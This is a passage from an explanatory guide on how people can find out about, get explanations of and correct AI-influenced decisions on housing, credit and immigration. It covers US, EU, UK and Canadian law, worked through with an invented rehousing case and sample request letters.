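None of this will help the tenant against a public housing office, although a private landlord using the same software would have to send the notice. In a cover letter to the October draft, the department said that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, but encouraged them to comply voluntarily. That largely settles the doubt about public offices, because the attorney general enforces the Act.

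However, the landlord might not be punished for failing to give notice. The AI company xAI has sued to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules are adopted, to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also bars action over violations that occur before those 14 days end. If the case is still running in January, a company that sends no notices that month may never face a penalty.

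Colorado's older privacy act can also help people find out about a decision. It lets them opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and loans. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company may refuse the opt-out if a human was sufficiently involved, but must then give the person certain information about the decision, so a request can be useful even if it is certain to be refused.

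### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from a complete application to tell the applicant of a refusal. It must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes the standard that the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore can't cite a short employment history if its model lowered the applicant's score for something else.

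In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute stayed in place, so a lender that treats the withdrawal as permission to send vague reasons is taking a risk.

The Bureau then rewrote parts of Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the core changes, but one change it does list limits how applicants can use the reasons they receive. They can no longer bring a claim under the regulation because a neutral factor disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the lender intended that factor as a proxy for the group.

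The notice that federal law requires when a lender refuses a loan doesn't have to mention AI. The lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying that a model selected it. In Colorado, a lender may use the federal notice to meet its state duties only if the notice also satisfies the state's requirements, so a refused borrower there should learn both the reasons and the software's role.

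PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused credit over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. If it came from a credit reporting agency, the lender must name the agency, and the borrower can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors. If she supplied the record herself, there may be no agency file to dispute.

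### Asking the office and requesting the data

Outside these notice regimes, the tenant has to ask whether any software summarised, sorted or scored her application. The office can answer "no" in good faith and still be wrong, because it may not know what its staff used. Barnes & Thornburg warn that recruiters and managers may use public AI tools without their employer knowing, and the UK's borders inspector found evidence of unauthorised use in asylum work. The tenant should therefore ask the office to check with the officer who handled her case.

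In the EU and the UK, the tenant can also request her personal data, whether or not the decision was automated. Article 15 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart entitle her to a copy of the data the office holds about her, and to know what it uses them for, where they came from and who receives them. Personal data include other people's assessments of her. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. On the same reasoning, the tenant can ask for the information that went into the software, the generated summary, the category, the score of 42 and the officer's case notes about her. She doesn't need a special form. In the UK even a telephone call can count as an access request, so her question may already have started the time limit for a reply.

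The right covers data about her, but mostly not the rules of the scoring system. The threshold of 60 and the 25 points for a medical letter apply to every applicant, so the office may leave them out of its reply. The Court similarly held in *YS*, a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were.

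She may also want to know who looked at her file. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank asked which employees had consulted his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the decision had to take account of the employees' own rights. Like the SCHUFA judgment, that ruling doesn't bind UK courts. The tenant already has the officer's name, since he signed the letter, so it matters much more to her when he opened the summary and whether he opened anything else.

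The office normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. It may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. It can also remove information about other people and legally privileged advice. UK law has further exemptions, including one for immigration control, and a UK organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Trade secrets may limit what the office discloses but don't normally justify withholding everything.

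A month can be too long to wait for a reply to a data request. For example, an applicant in England has only 21 days to ask for a review of a homelessness decision. Someone with a deadline this short should submit the challenge first and add any information from the data request later.

### Public registers and freedom of information

To find the rules that apply to everyone, the tenant can check the records that the UK government publishes under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record, such as the DWP's for its letter scanner, describes what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use the output. Central government departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public, subject to exemptions. Councils are only encouraged to publish records, so if the tenant finds none for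 her council's housing office, she can't conclude that it uses no AI.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records on the register in January 2025, almost a year after the government made publication compulsory for departments. The register has grown since, but outsiders can't tell how complete it is without a list of the tools that should be on it. Even a complete register would describe tools only in general, so it wouldn't show whether a tool had processed a particular application or what it had produced.

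Anyone can also make a freedom of information request to a UK public authority for information it has on record, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer. The tenant could ask for the points table, the threshold, the instructions to staff and any figures on how often officers depart from the score. Those figures, which she can't get from her own file, would be the best evidence for a claim that officers approve the scores without properly considering them.

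The office can refuse if the search would cost too much, which for a council means more than about 18 hours' work, or if disclosure would harm commercial interests and the public interest favours secrecy. It can also reply that it has never collected the figures, since the law doesn't require it to create them. These requests still produce information that registers leave out. Open Rights Group drew partly on such replies for its briefing, which reported that specialists had checked few of the live asylum summaries. The US has an equivalent federal law, which requesters have used to seek records about an AI pilot in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

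### A request in the rehousing case

If the tenant asks for "everything about AI", she invites a vague reply. She could write this instead:

> Your office refused my application for urgent rehousing. Please treat this letter as a request for my personal data. Where a question goes beyond my personal data, please answer it under freedom of information law.
>
> 1. Which software summarised, categorised, scored or ranked my application, or drafted your letter to me? Please include any chatbot or other general tool that staff used.
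> 2. Please send me each summary, category, score and draft that the software produced about me, with its date, including any that staff later changed.
> 3. Which of my documents did the software process? Did it process my medical letter?
> 4. Who read each output before the decision, by name or job title, and when?
> 5. What else did that person read? Did they open the medical letter itself?
> 6. Which version of the software and which scoring rules did your office use that day?
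>
> Please keep all of these records until my challenge is over.

The third question distinguishes between two faults that look the same from outside. The software may never have processed the medical letter, perhaps because it couldn't read the scan, in which case other tenants who sent scanned letters have probably lost points too. Or it may have processed the letter but left it out when summarising.

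The office may answer the fifth question with a stock sentence, such as "the officer considered all the available evidence". If it does, the tenant should press for the list of documents. If the office admits it has no record of what the officer opened, that also helps her, because the office will then struggle to show that his involvement was meaningful.

### What the office has to log

The office can answer these questions reliably only from records it made at the time. It can't reconstruct the decision by running the application through the software again, because the version may have changed and a language model can produce a different summary each time. For the invented case, an adequate log might look like this:

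| What the tenant asks | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Summary tool, version 3.2, with the scoring rules of 1 May |
| Documents processed | Application form only; medical letter received but not processed |
| Outputs | Saved copies of the summary, the category "general enquiry" and the score of 42 |
| Who read them | The housing officer opened all three at 10.14 and refused the application at 10.17 |
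| What else he read | No other document opened |
| Refusal letter | The AI draft, with the officer's changes marked |

Few laws require all of this. Colorado's Act requires developers and deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. It mentions version identifiers and changelogs, but not what the official read. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, proposed keeping records of what human reviewers actually considered. A company may want such records anyway, because under the October draft, evidence that the decision-maker had independently analysed the primary evidence could help the company rebut the presumption that a score had influenced the outcome. Barnes & Thornburg advises employers to document how their staff evaluate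 AI outputs, in case they have to show that a decision was independent.

The AI Act's logging duty, which also will not apply until the high-risk rules do, requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. That is short for a dispute that may go through an internal review before it reaches a court. The logs may not record which other documents the official opened, since he would probably open them in different software.

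Detailed logs have a drawback for staff, who would be closely monitored as they work. The logs can also mislead, because an officer who knows that the office records which files he opens may click through all of them without reading any, making a careless decision look careful. Logs are better evidence that something was not read, since a medical letter that nobody opened cannot have been read.

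## What must an explanation contain, and how can it protect trade secrets?

An access log can show the tenant that the officer never opened her medical letter, but she needs an explanation to learn how the software turned the rest of her application into a score of 42 and what would have raised it to 60. The housing office may reply that a full explanation would reveal its supplier's trade secrets. The EU's highest court dealt with both problems in February 2025, in a case about a cheap phone contract.

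### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that specialises in them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what followed.

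CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that, because of a trade secret, it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, which seems to contradict the finding that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic or, at least, adequate reasons for withholding it.

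D&B told her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused on the ground that D&B had already done enough. When she challenged that refusal, the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what exactly D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
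- the value D&B had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value (a rule might, for example, treat everyone in their thirties alike)

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether D&B's account was true. With all this information, CK could have recalculated her own score, but she would also have had most of what D&B sells, along with other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required D&B to disclose that much.

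The Court answered more than five years after the judgment CK was trying to enforce. It held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step. It also can't refuse because the process is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. According to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), she must also be able to understand how the company used them. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

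The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list, although it did not rule out any item on it. The word "actually" may have been more useful to CK. If D&B had used one profile to advise the operator and described another to her, she could get a copy of the one it had used, and D&B had to explain how it had produced that profile.

National authorities have since rejected several kinds of uninformative explanation. Within two weeks, Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the credit industry that a blanket description would probably not be enough and that each reply must address the individual's own case. In late 2025, the German court that had referred the SCHUFA case to the EU Court of Justice found that SCHUFA had not properly explained a score of 85.96% to a woman whose loan application later failed (PPC Land, *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores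 hurt consumers*). The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation specific to the individual, because abstract information is not enough.

In 2023, SCHUFA sent four other people tables of their scores, rating grades and repayment probabilities, and referred them to the internet for more information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered these replies inadequate in October 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026).

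German courts have not settled whether a company must also disclose how much weight it gives each factor. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court held that it must, and that trade secrecy was no defence. A higher court in Dresden also ordered SCHUFA to disclose weightings, but the BGH set that order aside for a different reason and sent the cases back.

### Secrets that only a judge sees

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see. Closed disclosure means showing protected information to a court or regulator but not to the public, and not necessarily to the other party.

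The judgment, read literally, requires a company to send the material to an authority whenever it claims a secret. The Datenschutzbehörde seems to expect this only when it needs the material to weigh the interests, which is more workable. In practice, the person would receive a partial explanation, complain that it was too thin, and leave the regulator to demand the rest. The regulator can then check whether the information is really secret and whether the explanation matches the calculation the company ran, neither of which the person can check herself. The mismatch in CK's case shows why the second check matters, since a company that keeps its method secret may also be hiding a mistake.

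Closed disclosure prevents the person from rebutting information used against her. EU law on the theft and misuse of trade secrets lets a judge restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Court did not require this in data protection disputes, but a regulator or court could still do something similar, such as letting the tenant's adviser read the scoring rules if the adviser promises not to disclose them.

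### Whether the ruling covers human decisions

CK's right to an explanation came from a provision about solely automated decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a company must tell people whether such decisions exist and, "at least in those cases", give meaningful information about the logic behind them. The words "at least" leave room to argue that people are sometimes entitled to the same information about a human decision.

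Courts have not been receptive to that argument. The Court of Justice tied the explanation to the rights to state one's case and contest the outcome, which the GDPR grants only for solely automated decisions. In a case before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), a man sought an explanation of a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court ruled for him after finding that such companies could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by instalments or on invoice, but it never established that this company had refused him. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the possibility of an automated decision was not enough.

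The BGH took the same view in the SCHUFA cases but made the proof easier. Claimants must show that the score was decisive for another company's decision, though dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) explains that the court will presume this if SCHUFA sent the company a score and a refusal followed soon afterwards. German legislation on credit scores goes further from 20 November 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) notes that it requires a transparent explanation even if nobody has refused the person anything.

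It would be a modest step to presume the same when an officer opens a score at 10.14 and refuses the application at 10.17. But the German rule concerns scores that one company sends to another, so the tenant couldn't count on a court extending it.

If the refusal of her application counts as a human decision, she probably has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score. The Court's reasoning on trade secrets should still help her, because it drew on earlier rulings about access to personal data and evidence in civil litigation, which didn't depend on automation. An office that withheld the summary of her application as its supplier's secret would have to justify that, and it couldn't use the secret as a reason to send her nothing. She would get only information about herself, though. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) describes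 another Austrian ruling of June 2026, in which the Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics behind a man's credit score were not his personal data, although the score was.

The Court's main reason for requiring an explanation applies equally to AI-influenced decisions made by a person. People can't contest a result they don't understand, and the officer's signature doesn't make a score of 42 easier to understand. But the officer may also have had other reasons, in which case explaining only the score would misdescribe the decision. A good explanation therefore has to cover both how the software reached its output and what the officer did with it.

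### What the housing office could write

The office could give the tenant such an explanation in a short letter:

> We have refused your application for urgent rehousing. Our software gave it 42 points, and an application needs 60 to count as urgent. The software recorded no medical evidence. With a medical letter, your application would have scored 67. The software also classed your application as a general enquiry. The officer who made the decision read the software's summary, category and score, but none of your documents. If you sent us a medical letter, please tell us. An officer will read it and decide again.

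The tenant can now contest the record, because she did send a letter. She can also contest the category, because she asked for rehousing and wasn't making an enquiry, and object that the officer read none of her documents. If she had been given only a counterfactual, she would have learned only about the letter.

Most of the system stays hidden. She doesn't learn how many points the office gives for overcrowding or time on the waiting list, how the supplier built the summary tool, or anything about other applicants. The office's letter does reveal that a medical letter earns 25 points, the difference between 42 and 67. To protect even that, the office could write that a medical letter would have taken her "above 60", which would reveal only that it earns more than 18 points.

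An English council would struggle to claim that its points system is a trade secret, because it must publish a summary of its housing allocation scheme and let people inspect the full version. The supplier's code may be a trade secret, but the tenant doesn't need it to understand the decision.

She would need to know more if a medical letter earned only 10 points, making her corrected score 52. The missing letter would then no longer explain the refusal, and her complaint would be that the scheme gives too little weight to illness. To argue that, she would have to know how it scores different medical conditions and what else earns points.

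The ICO, the UK regulator, has a similar list in its draft guidance on solely automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). An organisation must give people information about the specific decision made about them and can't just repeat its privacy notice. It should say which factors contributed, whether it used profiling and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. When it sends the decision, it should also explain how to respond. For a loan, the ICO suggests the borrower might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

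A list of contributing factors would not have helped the tenant much, because the medical letter contributed nothing and she would have had to notice that it was missing. The ICO's suggestion to say what data the system processed would have helped her more, particularly if the office had listed each document. The ICO also wants systems to keep an audit trail of the key points in each decision.

### Layers of disclosure

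An organisation doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and explaining nothing. It can give different information to different people:

| Layer | Who sees it | In the rehousing case |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reasons | The tenant | Her score, the threshold and the missing letter |
| General method | Anyone | What the software does and which kinds of evidence earn points |
| Test results | Anyone | How often summaries omit a document, with separate figures for scanned letters |
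| Closed disclosure | A regulator or court | The full scoring rules and the supplier's instructions to the summary tool |
| Independent expert | The expert, who reports findings but not secrets | A rerun of her application with the letter included |

The individual reasons should be enough to settle most disputes. If the office accepts that it had the letter, nobody needs to inspect the software. The general method matters when someone objects to a rule, as the tenant would if her corrected score were 52.

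Test results are probably the most neglected layer. A supplier can disclose that its tool misses one scanned letter in ten without revealing how the tool works. The figure would embarrass the supplier, but it would hardly help a competitor build anything. It would also make the tenant's unlikely-sounding complaint plausible.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US federal agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, keep a dossier on every AI system they use in an official action. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and courts could examine it as part of the record. Judges would ask whether the agency had audited the system properly, rather than defer to the agency's expertise. Caputo argues that this would reduce the burden of oversight, because one evaluation can serve thousands of decisions. It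 would be less useful to a person whose case went wrong, because a summary tool that works 99% of the time could pass its audit and still have failed in that case.

An independent expert can examine the individual case as well as the system. The expert can see the secret rules, run the application with and without the letter, and report both scores. But experts cost money, and CK's case suggests that they may ask for more than a court will order. Using one makes most sense when the organisation disputes the error or when the same error may have harmed many people.

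### Trade secrets in American law

Under California's privacy rules, a business that receives an access request must explain the logic of its technology in plain language, so that the person can understand how it processed her data to produce the output. But the business may leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its security or its defences against fraud, both from this explanation and from the notice it gives before using the technology. Unlike the EU ruling, the rules don't routinely put the withheld information before a regulator or judge. A person who doubts that the information is secret has to persuade the state to investigate.

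The American case *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how much can depend on what a court expects the human decision-maker to do. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk assessment from a program called COMPAS, which rated him likely to reoffend. The program's developer treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how it had calculated his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway. It also said that, in future, judges must not let the score determine a sentence and must receive a written warning with it about the program's limitations, including its secrecy.

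A federal court in Texas took a different view a year later. Houston's school district had rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much they improved their pupils' test results, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The company that owned the model kept the details secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and it told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's. The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were right. He did not order the company to publish its model, and said that if the district's policy was incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was to drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over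 scores the teachers couldn't verify.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. In Wisconsin, the court believed that the judge had made his own decision and that Loomis could at least check the inputs. In Houston, teachers could lose their jobs because of scores that nobody outside the company could verify. The Houston decision is well known but was only a ruling before trial, which makes it weaker authority. Its approach to secrecy is still sensible. Under that approach, a public body may be unable to rely on a score while keeping its workings secret.

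The tenant's case is closer to Houston than to Loomis. Her officer had no reasons besides the score and did not know what had gone into it. The tenant does not know that the software recorded no medical evidence, whereas Loomis could see the answers his score was based on.

### Copying and gaming

Companies worry that competitors will use explanations to copy their systems. A simple points table is vulnerable to this. If each refusal letter gives exact scores and names one missing item, someone who collects a dozen letters could reconstruct a dozen rules. Complex models are harder to copy, but someone who can submit thousands of invented cases to one can train an imitation on the answers. Both methods require many answers, and a single letter to one tenant reveals very little. Organisations can therefore protect themselves by limiting how many questions each person may ask and by leaving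 out exact numbers where they don't matter.

Organisations also worry that applicants will game the rules. Once tenants know that medical letters earn points, more of them will send one. If the letters are genuine, the office learns about needs it would otherwise have missed. There is a problem only if false letters are easy to obtain, and then the office should check the letters rather than hide the rule. Hiding it mainly hurts honest applicants who don't know what to send. Gaming is a stronger reason for secrecy in fraud detection, where telling suspects which signal exposed them helps them avoid it next time.

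Credit scoring suggests that companies can disclose a good deal about how they score people and stay in business. FICO, whose scores most US lenders use, publishes the approximate weight of each category of information, such as 35% for payment history, and still sells its scores. According to t3n's *BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score* (2026), SCHUFA, despite its earlier secrecy, introduced a score in March 2026 that uses 12 defined criteria, and now advertises it as transparent. These examples don't show how many people gamed the scores, but they weaken the claim that naming its criteria would destroy a company's business.

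### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

Counterfactual explanations appeal to both courts and companies because they are easy to generate, most people understand them, and the company doesn't have to disclose its model's internal workings. The researchers who popularised them in 2017 also argued that they would help people contest decisions. Two recent philosophical papers express doubt that they help very much.

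*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview. This counterfactual is useful if she plans to apply again, but it assumes the rejection was right and doesn't help her find out whether the software misread the internships she already had. The paper concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

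*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* makes the point more formally. Suppose a bank lends to people whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold, τ. It doesn't know a customer's true probability, p(x), where x is her real circumstances. It has a model's estimate, p̂(x̃), where x̃ is the information on file. The decision is wrong by the bank's own standards if p(x) and p̂(x̃) fall on different sides of τ. This can happen because the file, the model or both are wrong.

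A counterfactual identifies a change to the information on file that would move the model's estimate across the threshold. It shows how the model behaves for cases close to the customer's, but not whether her file is accurate or the estimate is right. If she learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she can reasonably suspect a fault in the model. But the fault may be in how the model treats slightly different customers, and her own refusal could still be correct.

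The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse a decision. The first is false information on file, if correcting it would change the result. This applies to the tenant, who scores 42 points on file but would score 67 on her real circumstances, with the threshold in between. The second is evidence that the system never considered but that would outweigh what it did consider, such as a doctor's warning that she can no longer climb the stairs to her flat, if the points scheme didn't count it. The third is disagreement between models. If several equally well-supported models would reach different decisions about the same person, the organisation has little basis for holding her to the decision of the model it happened to choose. An affected person can't discover this from a letter, because the organisation or an independent expert would have to run the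 other models.

These objections make the Court's suggestion in CK's case seem a little odd. The Court said that the main purpose of an explanation is to help people state their case and contest the result, but its example was a technique more useful for telling them how to do well next time. But the Court also noted that people have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct. A counterfactual helps much more with a challenge when it comes with a copy of the recorded data, because the person can compare that data with what she knows about her own life.

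*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes another improvement, letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The tenant could ask what happens if the software counts her medical letter, instead of hoping the office picks that example. Limiting the number of tests would also make the model harder to copy.

### Reasons the official never had

D&B had to explain the principles it had "actually applied", and American lenders must give the factors they "actually considered or scored". An AI-drafted letter can easily fail that standard even if every sentence is true.

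Suppose the officer sees the score of 42, decides to refuse and asks a language model to write the letter. The model receives the outcome, the summary and perhaps the office's housing policy. It has no access to the officer's thinking, so it produces reasons that would suit a refusal, for example that the tenant's present flat is large enough for her household. The flat may be large enough, but the officer never considered its size.

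The office might reply that the officer read the draft, agreed with it and signed it, so the reasons became his, just as when officials sign letters that colleagues wrote for them. This is right if he considered the reasons while he could still change his mind. If he had already decided and was only checking that the letter sounded right, the reasons justify the decision but do not explain why he made it.

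A careless draft can hurt the office too, because an office that sends out a language model's reasons may later have to defend them. In *Ermakov* (1995), a case about a homeless family, the Court of Appeal in England refused to let Westminster council replace the reasons in its decision letter with different ones once the dispute had reached court.

The affected person can check the letter against the file. She should compare each reason with the documents she sent, and then with any notes that the officer made before the letter existed:

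| The letter's statement | What to look for | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| "You have provided no medical evidence" | The medical letter and proof that she sent it | The reason is false |
| "Your present home is suitable" | A note about her home from before the draft | Without one, the software may have supplied the reason |
| "We considered all the evidence" | The record of which documents the officer opened | If he opened none, the statement is false |

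Vague letters are harder to check than specific ones. Kémy Adé could spot the invented job duties in her Canadian refusal letter because they were specific. If the letter had said only that her duties did not match her application, she might have thought an officer had judged her real job harshly.

Canada now sends many refused applicants the officer's decision note along with the refusal letter. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, this covers study permits, work permits and most permanent residence applications, though the department may remove parts of a note. The guidance also says that people who go to the Federal Court should state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have the note, so that the court can request the complete reasons. The note therefore helps applicants check the letter but does not fully explain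 the decision.

The notes themselves can be formulaic. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* discusses court challenges to Chinook, a tool that officers use to process applications in bulk. Canadian courts won't overturn a refusal because of speculation about the tool, and the applicant must show how it affected her own case. The article describes cases as more difficult when the reasons suggest that the officer didn't engage with the application, such as a study permit refusal with largely boilerplate notes.

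An office can make its reasons easier to trust by having the officer write them down in a sentence or two before the drafting tool opens. In the tenant's case, an honest note would have read "Score 42, below 60, no medical evidence". She could have responded by sending a copy of her letter.

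## How can wrong data, inferences and AI-written summaries be corrected?

If the tenant sends the housing office another copy of her medical letter, her file may still contain the category "general enquiry", a score of 42 and a summary that omits the letter. The next officer to open the file would see what the first one saw. She also needs the office to correct the file, and the correction she should ask for depends on the kind of error.

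A file can contain a wrong fact or omit one that matters. It can also contain a wrong inference or label based on the facts, or AI-written text that misstates its source. For example, a summary might say that the tenant reports no health problems when her form describes several.

| Error | Example | What to ask for | The reply to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The file shows two people in the household instead of four | Replace the entry | "Please send proof" |
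| Missing fact | The file shows no medical evidence | Add the letter | "We already have your letter", even if the software never processed it |
| Wrong inference or label | "General enquiry" | Correct the facts behind the label and assign it again | "That is our assessment" |
| Text that misstates its source | "Reports no health problems" | Compare the text with the source and withdraw it | "The summary is only an aid" |

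### Correcting and completing data under the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart apply even when a person made the decision. They require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay. It must also complete data that are incomplete for the purpose it uses them for, if necessary by adding a statement from the person the data are about.

The right to completion suits the tenant best. The office uses the summary to judge how urgently she needs a home, and for that purpose a summary without her medical evidence is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. If she asked for a correction instead, the office could say that it has nothing to correct.

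She should identify the entry, explain what is wrong with it, and attach the letter and any proof that she enclosed it the first time. The office normally has one month to act, as it does for a data request. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. While the office checks, she can use Article 18 to stop it from using the disputed data for most purposes.

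The office can ask for reasonable evidence before it corrects a record. In *Deldits* (2025), Hungary's asylum authority refused a refugee's request to correct his gender in its register because he had not proved that he had had surgery. The EU's Court of Justice held that the authority could ask for evidence reasonably needed to show that the entry was wrong, but could not require proof of surgery.

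Whether data are accurate also depends on why the organisation holds them. In *Nowak*, the case about exam scripts, the Court said that a candidate couldn't use this right to correct his wrong answers, because the script was meant to record what he knew on the day. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, lost some of his pages, or recorded comments that didn't reflect their real evaluation. The tenant's missing letter is much like the lost pages.

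### Opinions, predictions and labels

Inferences are harder to correct. The UK's Data Protection Act defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". ICO guidance says that an opinion is difficult to call inaccurate if the record shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. This is reasonable, because a doctor must be able to record a suspicion that the patient rejects. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the ICO expects the medical record to show both the diagnosis and the later findings, since the mistake may explain the treatment the patient received.

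EU regulators treated predictions similarly in their 2018 guidelines. In their example, a clinic's software places a man in the group most likely to get heart disease, and he never gets it. The label wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it meant only that he was more likely to fall ill. The regulators thought he could still add a statement to his record, based for instance on a more detailed examination. They also said the right to correction covers outputs such as profiles and scores, as well as the input data.

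These arguments for leaving opinions alone apply only when somebody has formed one. When the software labelled the tenant's application a general enquiry, nobody at the housing office had concluded that it was one. The office may argue that the officer adopted the label by acting on it. The label would then be his opinion, but it would be based on a false belief about what she sent, which she can correct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2011, when it treated a credit agency's poor rating of a company as a lawful opinion because the facts behind it were true.

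The tenant should therefore tell the office that its record of her evidence is wrong and ask it to recalculate her score. It would be unwise to argue that 42 is the wrong score, because it is the correct total for an application with no medical letter. If she thinks the scheme gives illness too few points, correction won't help her and she has to challenge the decision.

Generated text can also attribute an opinion to someone who never held it. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial of note-taking software in which a doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". If the doctor signs the note without removing such a conclusion, readers will take it for the doctor's view. The patient can use *Nowak* here, because what the doctor concluded is itself a fact and the note records it wrongly.

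A summary that only leaves things out is easier to defend than one that contains errors, because the organisation can say the omissions were reasonable. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, points out that deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgement, whereas transcription only has to match what people said. The affected person's best response is to ask who decided what to leave out, and whether that person had read the source.

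### Disputing an American credit report

The United States has a more detailed correction procedure for credit reports, which also covers the background reports that screening companies sell to landlords and employers. After a refusal based on such a report, the person has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dispute then goes through these stages:

1. She tells the agency which item is wrong or incomplete. This costs her nothing.
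2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute to the company that supplied the item, with the relevant information she sent.
3. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It can take up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during that time.
4. If the item is inaccurate or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the agency must delete or change it.
5. The agency sends her the results within five business days of finishing.
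6. If she still disagrees, she can add a short statement, which the agency must include or summarise in later reports.

The agency must also send the correction or her statement to anyone she names who received the report in the previous six months, or the previous two years if the report was for a job. The agency can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and must then tell her within five business days.

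Under the rule on unverifiable items, an agency can't keep an entry just because the affected person has failed to disprove it. Under the GDPR, organisations must be able to show that their data are accurate, but there is no fixed deadline after which they must delete data they haven't verified.

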